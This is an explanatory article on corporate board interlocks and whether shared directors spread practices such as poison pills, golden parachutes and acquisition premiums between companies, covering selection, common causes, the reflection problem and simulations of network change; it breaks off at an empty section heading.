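# Board interlocks and the spread of behavior between organizations

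## What a board interlock is and why shared behavior is hard to interpret

A board interlock exists when one person sits on the boards of two organizations. The organizations may be companies, foundations, universities or charities, though most of the research concerns large American companies. Interlocks became a public issue in 1912 and 1913, when the Pujo Committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the seats that a few New York bankers held across banks, railroads and industrial firms. Caiazza, Cannella and colleagues (2019), in *An Institutional Contingency Perspective of Interlocking Directorates*, identified 150 studies of interlocks published between 1914 and 2017, and noted that American and British assumptions about how companies work dominate even the research on other countries.

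Since the late 1980s, much of this work has been about whether interlocks spread behavior. For example, when a company adopts a defense against hostile takeovers, a director on its board might take the idea to the other boards she sits on. Researchers have also studied whether acquisitions, political donations and accounting abuses spread this way. The focal firm is the one whose decision they want to explain, and a prior adopter is a firm that already uses the practice. Researchers typically find that focal firms with ties to prior adopters adopt the practice more often than those without.

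That finding alone does not show that directors carry practices between organizations. Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population by any channel. Transmission is the part of diffusion that the shared director causes, meaning that without the tie, the second organization would have acted later or not at all. Researchers can see diffusion in company filings, but to identify transmission they would need to know what would have happened without the tie, which nobody observes.

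### Boards and the directors they share

A company's board hires and monitors the chief executive, approves mergers and other major transactions, and adopts governance policies. It delegates much of the detailed work to committees on auditing, nominations, governance and pay. These powers limit what an interlock could plausibly spread. The choice of payroll software, for example, rarely reaches the board. But many takeover defenses need the board's approval, so a director who has seen one at another company will be present when the board considers it.

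Board work is part-time. *Social Corporate Governance*, a legal study of director networks (McClane and Nili, 2021), reports that directors spend an average of 245 hours a year on each board, and cites a survey in which boards met an average of 8.2 times in 2017. A director can therefore keep a full-time job and still take several seats. Nominating committees encourage this by preferring candidates with board experience, partly for their skills and partly because they reassure investors, and there are few such candidates. Close to 40 percent of directors in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, sat on more than one board, as did all eight directors of Apple. Large investors discourage directors from holding too many seats. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had a policy of withholding its vote from outside directors with more than four.

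The kind of tie depends on the shared director's job. Inside directors are executives of the company, and outside directors are not. University of Oregon's *Director Interlocks* (2010), a set of course notes, uses "strong tie" for a link through an executive of one or both firms and "weak tie" for a link through someone who is an executive of neither. A chief executive who joins another company's board can bring her own firm's habits there and take ideas back to the company she runs. Someone who is an outside director on both boards has one vote on each and no staff at either company. Chief executives sometimes sit on each other's boards, which gives each a say over the other's pay and job.

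An indirect interlock links two organizations that share no director but each have a director on the board of a third. McClane and Nili argue that researchers should follow such chains further, because two directors with the same number of board seats may sit with colleagues who have very different numbers of contacts.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, restricts interlocks between competing corporations, but they still occur. *Anticompetitive Directors*, a *Columbia Law Review* article that draws on data about private companies, reports that 18.2 percent of the pharmaceutical and biotech companies with the best board data had at least one director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. Among IT software companies, the figure was 10.5 percent.

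Caiazza and colleagues describe two rival theories of why firms form these ties. Resource-dependence theory holds that firms seek ties to organizations that control something they need, as when a company that borrows heavily puts a banker on its board. Class hegemony theory treats interlocks as one of the ways a corporate elite keeps its position, along with private clubs and elite schools. Evidence on broken ties counts somewhat against the idea that firms design each link with a particular partner in mind. When a director dies or retires, most of the interlocks she created do not immediately reappear between the same pairs of firms, according to the University of Oregon notes. A company that depended on its link to a particular bank would presumably replace her with another banker from that bank. Many interlocks are probably by-products of a board choosing an experienced director who happened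 to sit on another board.

### How a director could carry a practice

The simplest route is private information. A director learns on one board that a law firm has devised a new kind of bonus plan, and mentions it to another. This should matter most while a practice is obscure, because once the financial press has explained it, every board can learn of it without her.

A director who has sat through an adoption at one firm also knows how the lawyers drafted the documents, how shareholders reacted and whether the chief executive regretted it. If the experience was bad, the tie makes the second firm less likely to adopt. A study that counts only adoptions will miss this influence or, worse, average it with cases where ties encouraged adoption, so that the effects offset each other.

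A director may also try to persuade the rest of the board. On a board the size of Apple's, she is one of eight directors, so her success depends on whether she chairs the relevant committee and whether the chief executive already leans her way. People who sit on several boards also develop shared norms about what a respectable company does, and a practice that seemed aggressive may seem ordinary after two or three respected colleagues have approved it elsewhere. Burris, in *Interlocking Directorates and Political Mobilization among Corporations and Corporate Elites*, lists similar mechanisms for political behavior: information that changes how a firm calculates its own interest, enforcement of group norms, and exposure to ideas current among other business leaders.

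Career incentives can spread a practice even when the director doesn't believe in it. A director who hopes for more board seats has reason to avoid a reputation as a troublemaker. If her other boards have accepted a policy that protects managers, voting against the same policy on this board could hurt her chances of getting another seat.

Bad practices can spread by any of these routes as easily as good ones. McClane and Nili cite some studies that associate interlocks with fewer corrections to published accounts, and others that associate them with manipulated earnings. They regard these results as seemingly in conflict, and suggest that the shape of the wider network explains some of the difference. But the results may conflict less than they suppose, because directors could carry honest accounting between some firms and dishonest accounting between others. The same pattern would also appear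 if directors carried nothing and companies simply chose them from firms about as careful as their own.

### Mizruchi's question

For a long time researchers mapped interlocks without showing that they affected anything. Mark Mizruchi, a sociologist at the University of Michigan and a leading student of interlocks, acknowledged this complaint in *Social Network Analysis* (1994). He wrote that, according to critics, network analysts had described social structures with elegant mathematics but had been less successful in showing that the structures changed behavior. He added that critics of research on ties between organizations pressed this point hardest.

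He replied that the evidence had changed. Before the mid-1980s, only a few studies had connected a firm's position in a network with what the firm did. By 1994 he could list studies that linked shared directors to takeover defenses, mergers and political strategy. Of these studies, the best known on takeover defenses is the sociologist Gerald Davis's study of "poison pills."

Two years later Mizruchi reviewed the field in "What Do Interlocks Do?", which became its standard reference. Smith and Sarabi (2021), in *"What do interlocks do" revisited*, analyzed 718 later publications that cite it. Mizruchi's review examined why interlocks form and what effects they have. It also took up what he called the "so what?" question, whether mapping interlocks helped explain how companies behave. Critics in those years also objected that researchers worked from lists of directors, which can show that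 two boards shared a member but not what that person said at either board or whether anyone listened.

The studies of the 1980s and early 1990s were a reasonable response to the criticism that interlocks predict nothing. However, the associations they found don't establish that behavior spreads through interlocks, because other explanations are possible.

### Selection

McClane and Nili describe Robert Napier, a Hewlett-Packard executive who specialized in corporate computing and died in 2003. He had served on other boards with directors of Hudson Highland Group, though he never joined Hudson's board. Shortly after his death, Hudson failed to maintain the computer systems it needed to comply with tax law. Its directors may have lost a friend they used to call for advice, or the systems might have failed anyway. McClane and Nili concede that nobody can know, and a single case like this can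 do little more than suggest a hypothesis. To test it, researchers have to compare many firms, and choosing the right comparison is difficult.

Selection produces similarity when like organizations choose the same or like-minded directors. A chief executive who dominates her board would rather recruit people who have been quiet on other boards, while a board that dominates its chief executive would rather have people with a record of asking questions. Either way, the new director's other companies will already resemble the one she joins when she arrives. A company that has already decided to make acquisitions may also recruit a director because she has been through several. The tie then comes before the acquisition, even though the acquisition would have happened without it.

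A hypothetical example shows how much similarity selection alone can produce between firms that share directors. In a population of firms, no director influences anyone, and each firm decides alone whether to adopt a practice. Half the firms are of a type that adopts it with probability 0.6, and the other half are of a type that adopts it with probability 0.2. Firms share directors only with firms of their own type, and each type has the same number of ties. Two firms "match" if both adopt the practice or neither does.

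| Pair of firms | Both adopt | Neither adopts | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, both of the high type | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 52% |
| Tied, both of the low type | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 68% |
| All tied pairs (average) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Random pairs (average adoption 0.4) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 52% |

Tied firms match 60 percent of the time and random pairs 52 percent, even though no firm has influenced another. The gap looks larger in the measure most studies use, the focal firm's chance of adopting given what its partner did. If the partner adopted, there is a 75 percent chance that both firms are the high type, and the focal firm adopts 50 percent of the time. If the partner did not adopt, the chance that both are the high type falls to one in three, and the focal firm adopts 33 percent of the time. A researcher who read this difference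 as influence would report that a tie to an adopter doubles the odds of adoption.

The usual remedy is to compare similar firms. A high-type firm adopts 60 percent of the time whatever its partner does, so a researcher who could see the types would find no effect. In practice, researchers have only proxies such as size, industry and past profits. Suppose a proxy classifies four in five firms correctly. Among focal firms labeled high, 57 percent of those with an adopting partner adopt, against 47 percent of the rest. Among those labeled low, the figures are 37 and 24 percent. Controlling for this fairly good proxy therefore only narrows the gap from 17 points to between 10 and 13.

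Knowing which firms adopted a practice first helps only a little in determining whether it spread through board ties. If firms already inclined to adopt the practice tend to share directors and to act earlier, ties to early adopters will predict the next adoptions even when no board influenced another, and the data will look as if the practice spread from board to board.

The example also shows why a count of matches or ties means little without a baseline. Zajac (1988), in *Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy*, raised this issue about ties. Earlier researchers had counted interlocks between firms in the same industry and treated them as a means of coordination. Zajac reexamined the data firm by firm and built a baseline for judging whether the number of interlocks among competitors was significant.

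### Common cause and mutual influence

Two tied organizations may act alike because of a common cause, such as an outside event or adviser that influences both. A wave of hostile bids in one industry will lead all its companies to look for defenses, and those companies may also share directors. Law firms are another likely common cause. McClane and Nili point to research on how networks of law firms transmit accounting practices. If two companies share both a director and a law firm, researchers who record only the director will attribute the lawyers' influence to her.

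Burris argues more broadly that interlocks are one of many kinds of ties, including clubs, schools, kinship, trade associations and nonprofit boards, and that a shared directorship may partly be a proxy for these other ties, which are harder to measure. If so, firms could influence each other with little of that influence passing through the boardroom.

Indirect interlocks are also hard to interpret. Two firms that share directors with the same third company may behave alike because those directors hear the same things there. But Mizruchi also describes an argument by the sociologist Ronald Burt that firms in equivalent positions copy one another because they compete for the favor of the same partners. A firm can observe and copy its rivals in this way without any help from a director.

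Even where influence between two firms is real, its size is hard to estimate, because each may be influencing the other at once. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ stand for the behavior of two tied firms, say their political spending. Each firm responds to the other with strength *b*, and each also has reasons of its own, *e*₁ and *e*₂:

*y*₁ = *b* *y*₂ + *e*₁  and  *y*₂ = *b* *y*₁ + *e*₂

Solving the two equations together gives *y*₂ = (*e*₂ + *b* *e*₁) / (1 − *b*²), so the second firm's behavior depends partly on the first firm's own reasons, *e*₁. If a researcher regresses *y*₁ on *y*₂, and the two sets of reasons are independent and equally variable, the estimate is 2*b* / (1 + *b*²) instead of *b*. A true influence of 0.2 would appear as 0.38, nearly double.

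The economist Charles Manski analyzed the general difficulty in 1993 and named it the reflection problem. A person and her mirror image move together, and an observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell from the movements which one caused the other. Manski showed formally that if people respond to both the average behavior of their group and the average characteristics of its members, it may be impossible to separate the two responses using data on behavior and characteristics, because average behavior itself depends on those characteristics.

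Dates ease the problem for decisions that a firm makes once, since a company that adopted a takeover defense in 1985 did not copy one that adopted it in 1987. They help little with donations made within a single election campaign. Natural experiments, in which ties or behavior change in ways the organizations did not choose, are more convincing. Later researchers have used directors' retirement ages and new state rules on lawsuits as natural experiments.

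### One tie and the whole network

A shared director can change what one board does even if interlocks don't spread the practice widely. Suppose each adopter has ties to seven firms that have not yet adopted, and each tie transmits the practice with probability 0.05. For a firm that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of adopting, one tie nearly doubles that chance, which is a large effect by the standards of social science. Yet each adopter passes the practice to only 0.35 other firms on average, so the chain dies out. Counting the firm that started it, the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.5 firms. For a practice to spread far this way, each adopter must bring in at least one more firm on average.

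How far a practice can spread therefore depends on how many ties there are and who holds them. One person with five board seats links ten pairs of companies. Five people with two seats each link only five pairs, even though they hold twice as many seats. For much of the twentieth century, an "inner circle" of directors who each sat on many large company boards held the American corporate network together. Chu and Davis (2016) found that no cohesive, far-reaching circle remained, and that the way companies now hire directors made it effectively impossible to re-create one. They also concluded that ties to companies that had already adopted a practice could no longer explain how it spread across the network as a whole. Because this conclusion concerns the whole network, a tie may still influence an individual board.

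A practice can also reach every company for reasons unrelated to interlocks. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange have audit committees composed entirely of independent directors because the exchange's listing rules require them. Any two of these companies therefore match on this point, whether or not they share a director.

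## Poison pills and golden parachutes in the 1980s

Poison pills are a better test of influence between boards than audit committees are, because no stock exchange required them and each board chose whether and when to adopt one. Catan (2017), in *The Insignificance of Clear Day Poison Pills*, notes that a board can adopt a pill at very short notice without asking the shareholders. Researchers therefore know who made the decision and when. Within six years, most of the largest American companies had adopted a pill.

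### How a poison pill works

A hostile bidder usually makes a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders and, unlike a merger, doesn't need the approval of the target's board. In the early 1980s many bidders made offers in two tiers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50. A bidder offers $65 a share in cash for half of them, and announces that once it has control it will force the remaining shareholders to trade their shares for bonds worth $45 a share. The average price is $55. A shareholder who thinks the company is worth $60 a share may sell anyway, because if the others sell and she doesn't, she gets $45.

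Martin Lipton, a New York lawyer who defended companies against takeovers, devised the poison pill with colleagues at his firm, Wachtell Lipton. The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan*, a history sympathetic to him, dates his first memo to clients about it to June 20, 1983. In the form that became standard, the company gives its shareholders one right for each share they own. The rights are worth almost nothing until someone tries to take over the company without the board's consent. They then let every shareholder except the bidder buy stock at a steep discount.

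Lipton's first version had only a "flip-over" provision, which let the target's remaining shareholders buy the bidder's stock at a discount if the bidder gained control and then merged the target into its own company. In the plan that Household International, a company best known for consumer lending, adopted in August 1984, each right let a shareholder buy $200 of the bidder's stock for $100. But a bidder could avoid the penalty by not merging. The financier James Goldsmith did this in 1985 after buying more than half of Crown Zellerbach, a paper company with a flip-over pill.

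A "flip-in" provision closes this gap by letting the other shareholders buy the target's own stock at a discount as soon as anyone's stake crosses a threshold, later commonly set between 10 and 20 percent. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 and a bidder buys 20 million of them. For each share they own, the other shareholders may buy two new ones for a total of $50, half the market price. If they all do, the company issues 160 million shares and the bidder's stake falls from 20 percent to 7.7 percent. The company is now worth $9 billion, including the $4 billion paid for the new shares, so each of its 260 million shares is worth about $34.60. The bidder has lost roughly $308 million of the $1 billion it spent. Lipton initially doubted that a flip-in was legal and left it out.

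The board can cancel the rights for a token payment. A bidder therefore has to win over the directors or replace them, which, according to Catan, gives the sitting board an effective veto over tender offers. *The Rise of Anti-Activist Poison Pills* (Eldar, Kirmse and Wittry, 2026) describes how companies have since adapted the pill for use against activist shareholders, with lower thresholds and clauses about investors who act together.

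### The Household ruling

By August 1983 three companies on the New York Stock Exchange had used Lipton's plan: Bell & Howell, ENSTAR and Lenox. Shareholders challenged the Bell & Howell plan in Delaware, where the court declined to block it on 48 hours' notice and never ruled on its validity. Crown Zellerbach adopted its pill in July 1984, and Household followed a month later by a board vote of 14 to 2. John Moran, a Household director whose own firm had discussed buying the company, sued to overturn the plan. In November 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it. Since about half of the largest American companies had incorporated in Delaware, the ruling settled the legal question for most boards that had been waiting.

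When the court ruled, under 5 percent of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies, had a pill. Over 35 percent had one a year later, and 60 percent did by the end of 1989. These figures understate how sharply behavior changed, because fewer companies were left to adopt a pill over time. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of companies still without a pill that adopted one in a year.

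| Period | Share with a pill at the end | Yearly adoption among those without one |
|---|---|---|
| July 1984 to November 1985 | under 5% | under 4% |
| November 1985 to November 1986 | over 35% | over 31% |
| November 1986 to December 1989 | 60% | about 15% |

The yearly rate of poison pill adoption rose at least eightfold after the ruling and then fell by about half. Any account of how pills spread has to explain this surge as well as why some companies adopted them before others.

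### Davis's study of who adopted first

In "Agents Without Principles?" (1991), Gerald Davis compared two explanations for why companies adopted poison pills. The first came from agency theory, in which managers are supposed to act for shareholders but may put their own interests first. A pill can protect a chief executive's job by defeating a bid that shareholders would welcome. On this view, pills should be most common where managers own little stock, and so lose little when a good bid fails, and where neither large shareholders nor independent directors keep them in check. The second explanation was that boards learned about the pill, or came to accept it, through directors who had seen it at other companies. To compare the two, Davis used measures of ownership, board composition, and each company's interlocks.

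He followed Fortune 500 companies from 1984 to 1989 and estimated an adoption-rate model. Such a model divides time into short periods and tracks which of the companies still without a pill adopt one in each period. A company drops out of the data once it adopts. A tie counts as a tie to a prior adopter only once the partner has adopted.

The number of ties to prior adopters was the best predictor of adoption. Companies with more interlocks of any kind also adopted sooner. These findings suggest that a company's own ownership and board structure don't fully explain when it adopted. They don't refute agency theory, since directors can spread a practice that mainly benefits managers.

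Chu and Davis, in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, reprint the coefficients from Davis's table. Let *I* be the company's total number of interlocks and *A* the number that lead to prior adopters. The model is then:

rate = baseline × exp[0.2094 ln(*I* + 1) + 0.643 ln(*A* + 1) − 0.1689 (ln(*A* + 1))²]

The logarithms mean that the first tie matters more than the fifth. Because the last term is negative, the rate peaks at about six ties to adopters and declines slightly after that.

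A hypothetical company has ten interlocks, none of them to a company with a pill, and a 4 percent chance of adopting one in a given quarter. If one of its ten partners adopts, the company still has ten interlocks, so the first term in the brackets stays the same. The other two terms together rise from zero to 0.643 × 0.693 − 0.1689 × 0.480, or about 0.36. Raising *e* to that power gives a multiplier of 1.44, so the company's chance of adopting rises from 4 percent to about 5.8 percent a quarter, or from 15 percent to 21 percent over a year. If six of the ten partners adopt, the multiplier is 1.84.

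Chu and Davis give larger figures when they summarize the 1991 results. They write that one tie to a prior adopter raised the adoption rate by about 60 percent, three ties more than doubled it, and six multiplied it by about 2.5. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the total number of interlocks stays fixed.

| Ties to prior adopters | Total interlocks fixed | Total interlocks rising from zero | Multiplier Chu and Davis quote |
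|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.66 | about 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 2.36 | more than 2 |
| 6 | 1.84 | 2.77 | about 2.5 |

The third column compares a company with no interlocks to one whose every interlock leads to an adopter. It comes close to the quoted figures for one and three ties but is too high for six, so neither reading reproduces all of them. The formula printed in the manuscript also contains an error. It takes the logarithm of the squared number of ties instead of squaring the logarithm. With that formula the rate would keep rising, although the manuscript reports a peak at six ties. Up to six ties, the two versions give similar results.

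The column with total interlocks fixed is the relevant one for transmission, because it describes what happens to a company when an existing partner adopts a pill. The other comparison also includes whatever makes well-connected companies adopt sooner in general, such as greater prominence or better advice. The effect of a single tie is therefore closer to 44 percent than to 60 percent.

Even the 44 percent may partly reflect selection, since companies that fear raiders may recruit directors from one another and then adopt around the same time. Davis's controls for ownership and board structure would remove only part of this bias.

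### The ruling and the lawyers

Interlocks cannot account for the surge in poison pill adoptions in 1986. In Davis's model, ties to adopters multiply a company's adoption rate by at most 1.84, but the rate for the Fortune 500 as a whole rose at least eightfold. Something that reached most companies at once must have caused most of the increase, and the Household ruling is the obvious candidate. Hostile bids were also common in those years and would have encouraged adoption too. Directors may still have influenced which companies adopted pills first once the law was clear.

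The ruling also creates a statistical problem. As more companies adopt pills, every company's count of ties to adopters goes up. If 5 percent of companies have a pill, a company with seven interlocks has on average 0.35 ties to adopters. If 35 percent have one, it has 2.45. Ties to adopters and new adoptions would therefore have been low before the ruling and much higher soon after it, even if directors had no influence. To avoid attributing the court's effect to directors, a researcher has to compare companies in the same quarter or let the baseline adoption rate vary over time. Comparing within a quarter removes anything that affects all companies equally, but it doesn't correct for well-connected companies responding faster to the ruling because they had better lawyers.

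Legal advice is the more serious rival explanation for the pill's spread. According to The Lipton Archive, Lipton sent clients a model form of the plan two months after his first memo and urged them to consider adopting it before any bid appeared. Two clients who followed his advice would have adopted similar plans at about the same time, whether or not they shared a director.

The lawyers are an alternative explanation to the shared director only if the second company hired them without her influence. If both companies had used Wachtell Lipton for years, the law firm is a common cause and the director may have contributed nothing. But if she saw the firm present the plan to one board and then recommended the firm to another, the plan spread through her even though a lawyer drafted it, because the second company would not have adopted it so soon otherwise. Telling these cases apart would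 require records of when each company hired its takeover lawyers.

The timing of adoption gives some indirect evidence that the directors who influenced it offered experience and reassurance more than news of the pill. Lipton's memo went out in June 1983, and the *Wall Street Journal* was using the phrase "poison pill" that same month, during the fight over Lenox. Yet two years later fewer than one large company in twenty had a pill. Boards and their advisers probably knew about the device but held back because a court might strike it down or because it looked disreputable.

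The texts of the pills may eventually allow a better test of whether pills spread through shared directors or shared lawyers. Anderson (2026) computed how much the texts differ from one another and used the results to build a family tree of the pill. A researcher could match such a tree to lists of directors and law firms. If interlocked companies tended to adopt pills close together even when their pills descended from different law firms' drafts, a shared lawyer would be a less likely explanation.

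Nobody can check directly whether the shared directors argued for the pill. In *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills*, Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry note that individual directors' votes are not public, so they study what happened to directors' careers instead. The vote tally at Household is known only because the case went to court.

Adopting a pill may also have been a minor decision. A board can adopt one within days of a bid, so a company without a pill may be nearly as well defended as a company with one. Coates (1999), in *The Contestability of Corporate Control*, criticized studies of takeover defenses for assuming that adoption changes how vulnerable a company is. After two decades of such studies, he wrote, the evidence did not support the common belief among legal academics that defenses reduce a company's value. If he is right, adopting a pill before any bid did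 little harm and changed little. Directors may easily sway one another on a decision like that, so the size of Davis's effect may be a poor guide to their influence on expensive decisions, such as buying another company.

### Golden parachutes

A golden parachute is a contract that pays an executive a large sum if she loses her job after a takeover. Like the pill, it needed the board's approval and spread among large companies during the takeover wave of the 1980s. Davis and Henrich Greve compared the two in "Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s" (1997). Pills spread quickly between boards that shared directors. Parachutes spread more slowly, and a company was more likely to adopt one if companies headquartered nearby had already done so.

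Parachutes followed geography rather than board interlocks, which suggests that selection alone does not explain the spread of pills. If interlocked companies adopted pills together only because they were alike, for instance in how much they feared raiders or indulged their chief executives, one would expect parachutes to cluster among them too, because both practices responded to the same threat and the same boards approved them. The difference suggests that something about the pill itself made it spread through boards. The test is not decisive, since a company's reasons for wanting a parachute might be unrelated to its reasons for wanting a pill.

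Davis and Greve attributed the difference to legitimacy. A director could defend the pill as a way to get shareholders a fair price and protect them from two-tier offers, and after November 1985 she could add that Delaware's highest court had upheld it. A parachute was harder to recommend to another board because it paid executives for losing their jobs, and an outside director who brought the idea from elsewhere would seem to be doing the chief executive a favor. Executives had good reason to want parachutes, and they could compare contracts with other executives in the same city whom they met socially or who used the same local lawyers. Their boards might then approve a contract that no outside director had proposed.

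Visibility may have mattered as well. Companies announced their pills, and the financial press reported on them. Parachute details appeared among the pay disclosures that companies sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, where directors of other companies could easily miss them. This would explain why pills spread faster, but it explains less well why they spread through shared directors, since boards could read about pills in the press. Legitimacy fits that pattern better, because a board that already knows about a practice may still want reassurance from someone it trusts.

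With only two practices to compare, it is hard to tell which of their differences was responsible. Tax law also penalized parachutes but not pills. In 1984 Congress imposed a 20 percent excise tax on executives who received parachutes worth at least three times their usual annual pay, and barred companies from deducting the excess. The tax may have slowed the spread of parachutes, or it may have encouraged it because companies could see how large a payment Congress would tolerate.

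Parachutes also varied a good deal between companies. *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded*, a later study of these contracts, starts from the idea that adopters modify a contested practice as it spreads, and analyzes differences in how extensive the plans were and how closely they resembled one another. A study that records only whether a company had a parachute treats a modest plan for one executive the same as a generous plan for twenty. It would also miss any influence a director had on the terms of a contract that the company would have signed anyway.

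### The end of the inner circle

The results on poison pills come from a period when American boards were unusually closely connected through shared directors. In 1974, more than 90 people each sat on five or more major corporate boards. Chu and Davis studied about 27,000 directors of S&P 1500 companies between 1997 and 2010 and found that this network collapsed after 2000.

| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
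| Average number of interlocks per company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Companies with more than 20 interlocks | 62 | 1 |
| Directors with six or more seats | 17 | 0 |
| Directors with exactly five seats | 44 | 11 |
| Average steps between two connected companies | 4.16 | 4.97 |

Distances between companies grew because boards changed whom they hired. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was about 2.2 times as likely to gain another as a director with one seat. By 2009, such a director was only about two thirds as likely. The change came abruptly between 2002 and 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Smaller boards don't explain the growth in distances, since the average board shrank only from 9.67 directors to 9.35. Nor does the arrival of new kinds of company, because distances also grew among the 403 companies that stayed in the index throughout.

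Directors with many seats had brought prestige and contacts before the scandals, but afterwards analysts and investors were more likely to regard them as too busy to do the job. From 2004 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from directors with more than six seats. That rule applied to fewer than ten people, so it can't have broken up the network by itself. Companies also began to set their own limits. General Motors allowed its outside directors to sit on up to four other public boards, and Altria allowed three.

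Chu and Davis tested whether the busiest directors had grown tired of accepting more seats by looking at companies that had received shareholder proposals, which are often a sign of discontent. In the late 1990s these companies tended to respond by hiring well-connected directors, but by 2009 they avoided them. Directors' workloads seem unlikely to explain that reversal, so the boards had probably changed their preferences.

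Chu and Davis then simulated director hiring year by year. When they used the preferences they had estimated from the data, distances in the simulated network ended up close to those in the real network in 2010. When they instead held the preferences at their 1997 to 2002 average and kept the share of first-time directors constant, distances stayed near their 1996 level. The change in hiring was therefore large enough to account for the change in the network. The decline applies to these large companies, but in a broader sample of firms, the share of directors who hold interlocking seats has risen.

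Work in Progress' *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?* (2017) reports that well-connected companies could once rely on their networks when activist shareholders made demands, but lost this advantage as the board network fragmented.

### Rerunning the pill on a thinner network

Chu and Davis used the 1991 coefficients to estimate how the pill would have spread on the 2010 network. They simulated its spread 1,000 times on each of two networks, one based on the interlocks of 593 large companies in 1982 and the other on those of the S&P 500 in 2010. Each run covered 20 quarters and kept the ties fixed. In every quarter, each company without a pill had a chance of adopting one that depended on its total interlocks and its ties to prior adopters. Chu and Davis scaled these chances so that adoption on the 1982 network followed the pattern Davis had observed in the 1980s.

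The pill still spread widely on the 2010 network, where on average 50 percent of companies had adopted it by the end, compared with 62 percent on the 1982 network. The networks differed more in which companies adopted it. In the tenth quarter, when adoption was fastest, companies with ties to three or more prior adopters made two thirds of the adoptions on the 1982 network but only one fourth on the 2010 network. On the 2010 network, a typical company did not have several ties to adopters until the pill was already common. Chu and Davis ran a similar exercise on executives' campaign contributions.

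In that quarter, half of the companies still without a pill had three or more ties to adopters, and they made two thirds of the adoptions. That two thirds is not the share of adoptions that interlocks caused, because these companies would have made half of the adoptions even if interlocks had no effect. They adopted at twice the rate of the other companies, and part of that gap comes from the separate effect that the formula gives to having many interlocks of any kind. On the 2010 network, a fifth of the remaining companies had three or more ties to adopters and made a quarter of the adoptions, a rate about a third higher than that of the other companies.

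The simulation also applies the effect per tie that Davis estimated for the 1980s to both networks. It can therefore show what fewer ties would do if each tie still had that effect, but not whether ties in 2010 actually had it. The effect might have become weaker, since by then lawyers and proxy advisers gave every board similar advice about takeover defenses, or stronger, if directors with fewer seats paid more attention to each. Chu and Davis had no data on actual pill adoptions in 2010 to test either possibility. Later researchers returned to adoption data, using changes in state rules on shareholder lawsuits to look for a causal effect.

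Chu and Davis also fitted the scaling to the 1980s, so it reflects the effects of the Household ruling, the wave of hostile bids and Lipton's memos to clients. A company in 2010 would not have faced any of these in the same form. The result that half of the companies would still adopt a pill therefore estimates what would have happened in the 1980s if companies had shared fewer directors, not how a new takeover defense would spread today.

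## Corporate acquisitions and the prices paid for them

Buying another company is a much bigger decision than adopting a poison pill. The buyer often spends a large part of its cash or issues new shares, and a board that regrets the purchase can't cancel it for a token payment, as it could a pill. If shared directors influence boards only on decisions that cost little to make and reverse, they should have little effect on acquisitions.

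Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, tested whether firms imitate the acquisitions of companies on whose boards their managers sit. For 327 firms between 1981 and 1990, she related the number of acquisitions each firm made to the number made by those companies. She left out the ties of outside directors, assuming that they had little say in strategy. Managers' ties should be the most likely to affect acquisitions, because managers help run the firm. Haunschild found that firms did imitate the acquisitions of these companies. She also examined rival interpretations and concluded that imitation explained the results better.

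Westphal, Seidel and Stewart (2001) later repeated her main test in *Second-Order Imitation*, using 433 companies from the Forbes and Fortune 500 lists in the early 1990s. They measured the change in each company's number of acquisitions from one two-year period to the next. The coefficient on the same change at tied companies was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.023. In Poisson regression, the model for counts that they used, a small coefficient can be read as a percentage. An increase of one acquisition at the tied companies therefore went with about 5 percent more acquisitions at the focal firm (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 10 percent). Twenty companies that would otherwise have made two acquisitions each would make 42 in total instead of 40. The percentage is rough because a change in acquisitions can be negative, which Poisson regression doesn't allow for.

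The 5 percent figure is for diversified acquisitions, in which the buyer and the target are in different industries. Westphal and colleagues followed Haunschild in separating these from related acquisitions by the first two digits of each company's industry code. In their main analysis, described below, they found very similar results for both types. Most interlocks link companies in different industries, so a shared director can rarely recommend a particular target in the focal firm's own industry. She is more likely to bring back a general view that buying companies is a good way to grow.

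### How much to pay

A buyer normally has to offer more than the target's market price. If the target's shares trade at $40 before the bid and the buyer pays $52, the premium is 30 percent. *How Much Is That Company Worth* (Haunschild, 1994) examined whether managers look to their interlock partners when they decide on the premium. Haunschild expected them to look also to professional firms, such as the investment banks that advise on deals, and expected both influences to be stronger when managers were unsure what the target was worth. Data on 453 acquisitions between 1986 and 1993 generally supported these arguments.

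The reason uncertainty should matter is easiest to see if the buyer is treated as combining two estimates. One is its own analysis of the target, with a typical error of *s*. The other is the premium its partners have paid, which is an imperfect guide because they bought different companies, with a typical error of *t*. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the partners' premium a weight of

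*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

Suppose the buyer's analysis supports a premium of 30 percent, its partners paid 50 percent, and *t* is 20 percentage points. If the buyer knows the target well and *s* is 10 points, the partners' premium gets a weight of 0.2 and the buyer offers 34 percent. If *s* is 20 points, the weight rises to 0.5 and the offer to 40 percent. For a target with a market value of $1 billion, the second offer is $60 million higher.

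This calculation assumes that the buyer wants an accurate price. Managers who want to protect themselves would behave in much the same way. A 50 percent premium is easier to defend to a board when one of its directors has approved a similar one elsewhere, and if the target is hard to value, nobody can easily show that the premium was too high. This would produce the same pattern in the data, but the imitation would not make the price more accurate.

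Premiums also reflect a board's decisions less directly than poison pills do, because the seller has to accept the price and a competing bidder can force it up. Interlocked companies that bid in the same hot market will pay similar premiums even if their directors never discuss them. But Haunschild considered professional advisers, a likely common cause of similar prices, alongside interlocks, while the 1991 study of poison pills did not consider law firms in this way.

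### When executives have other sources

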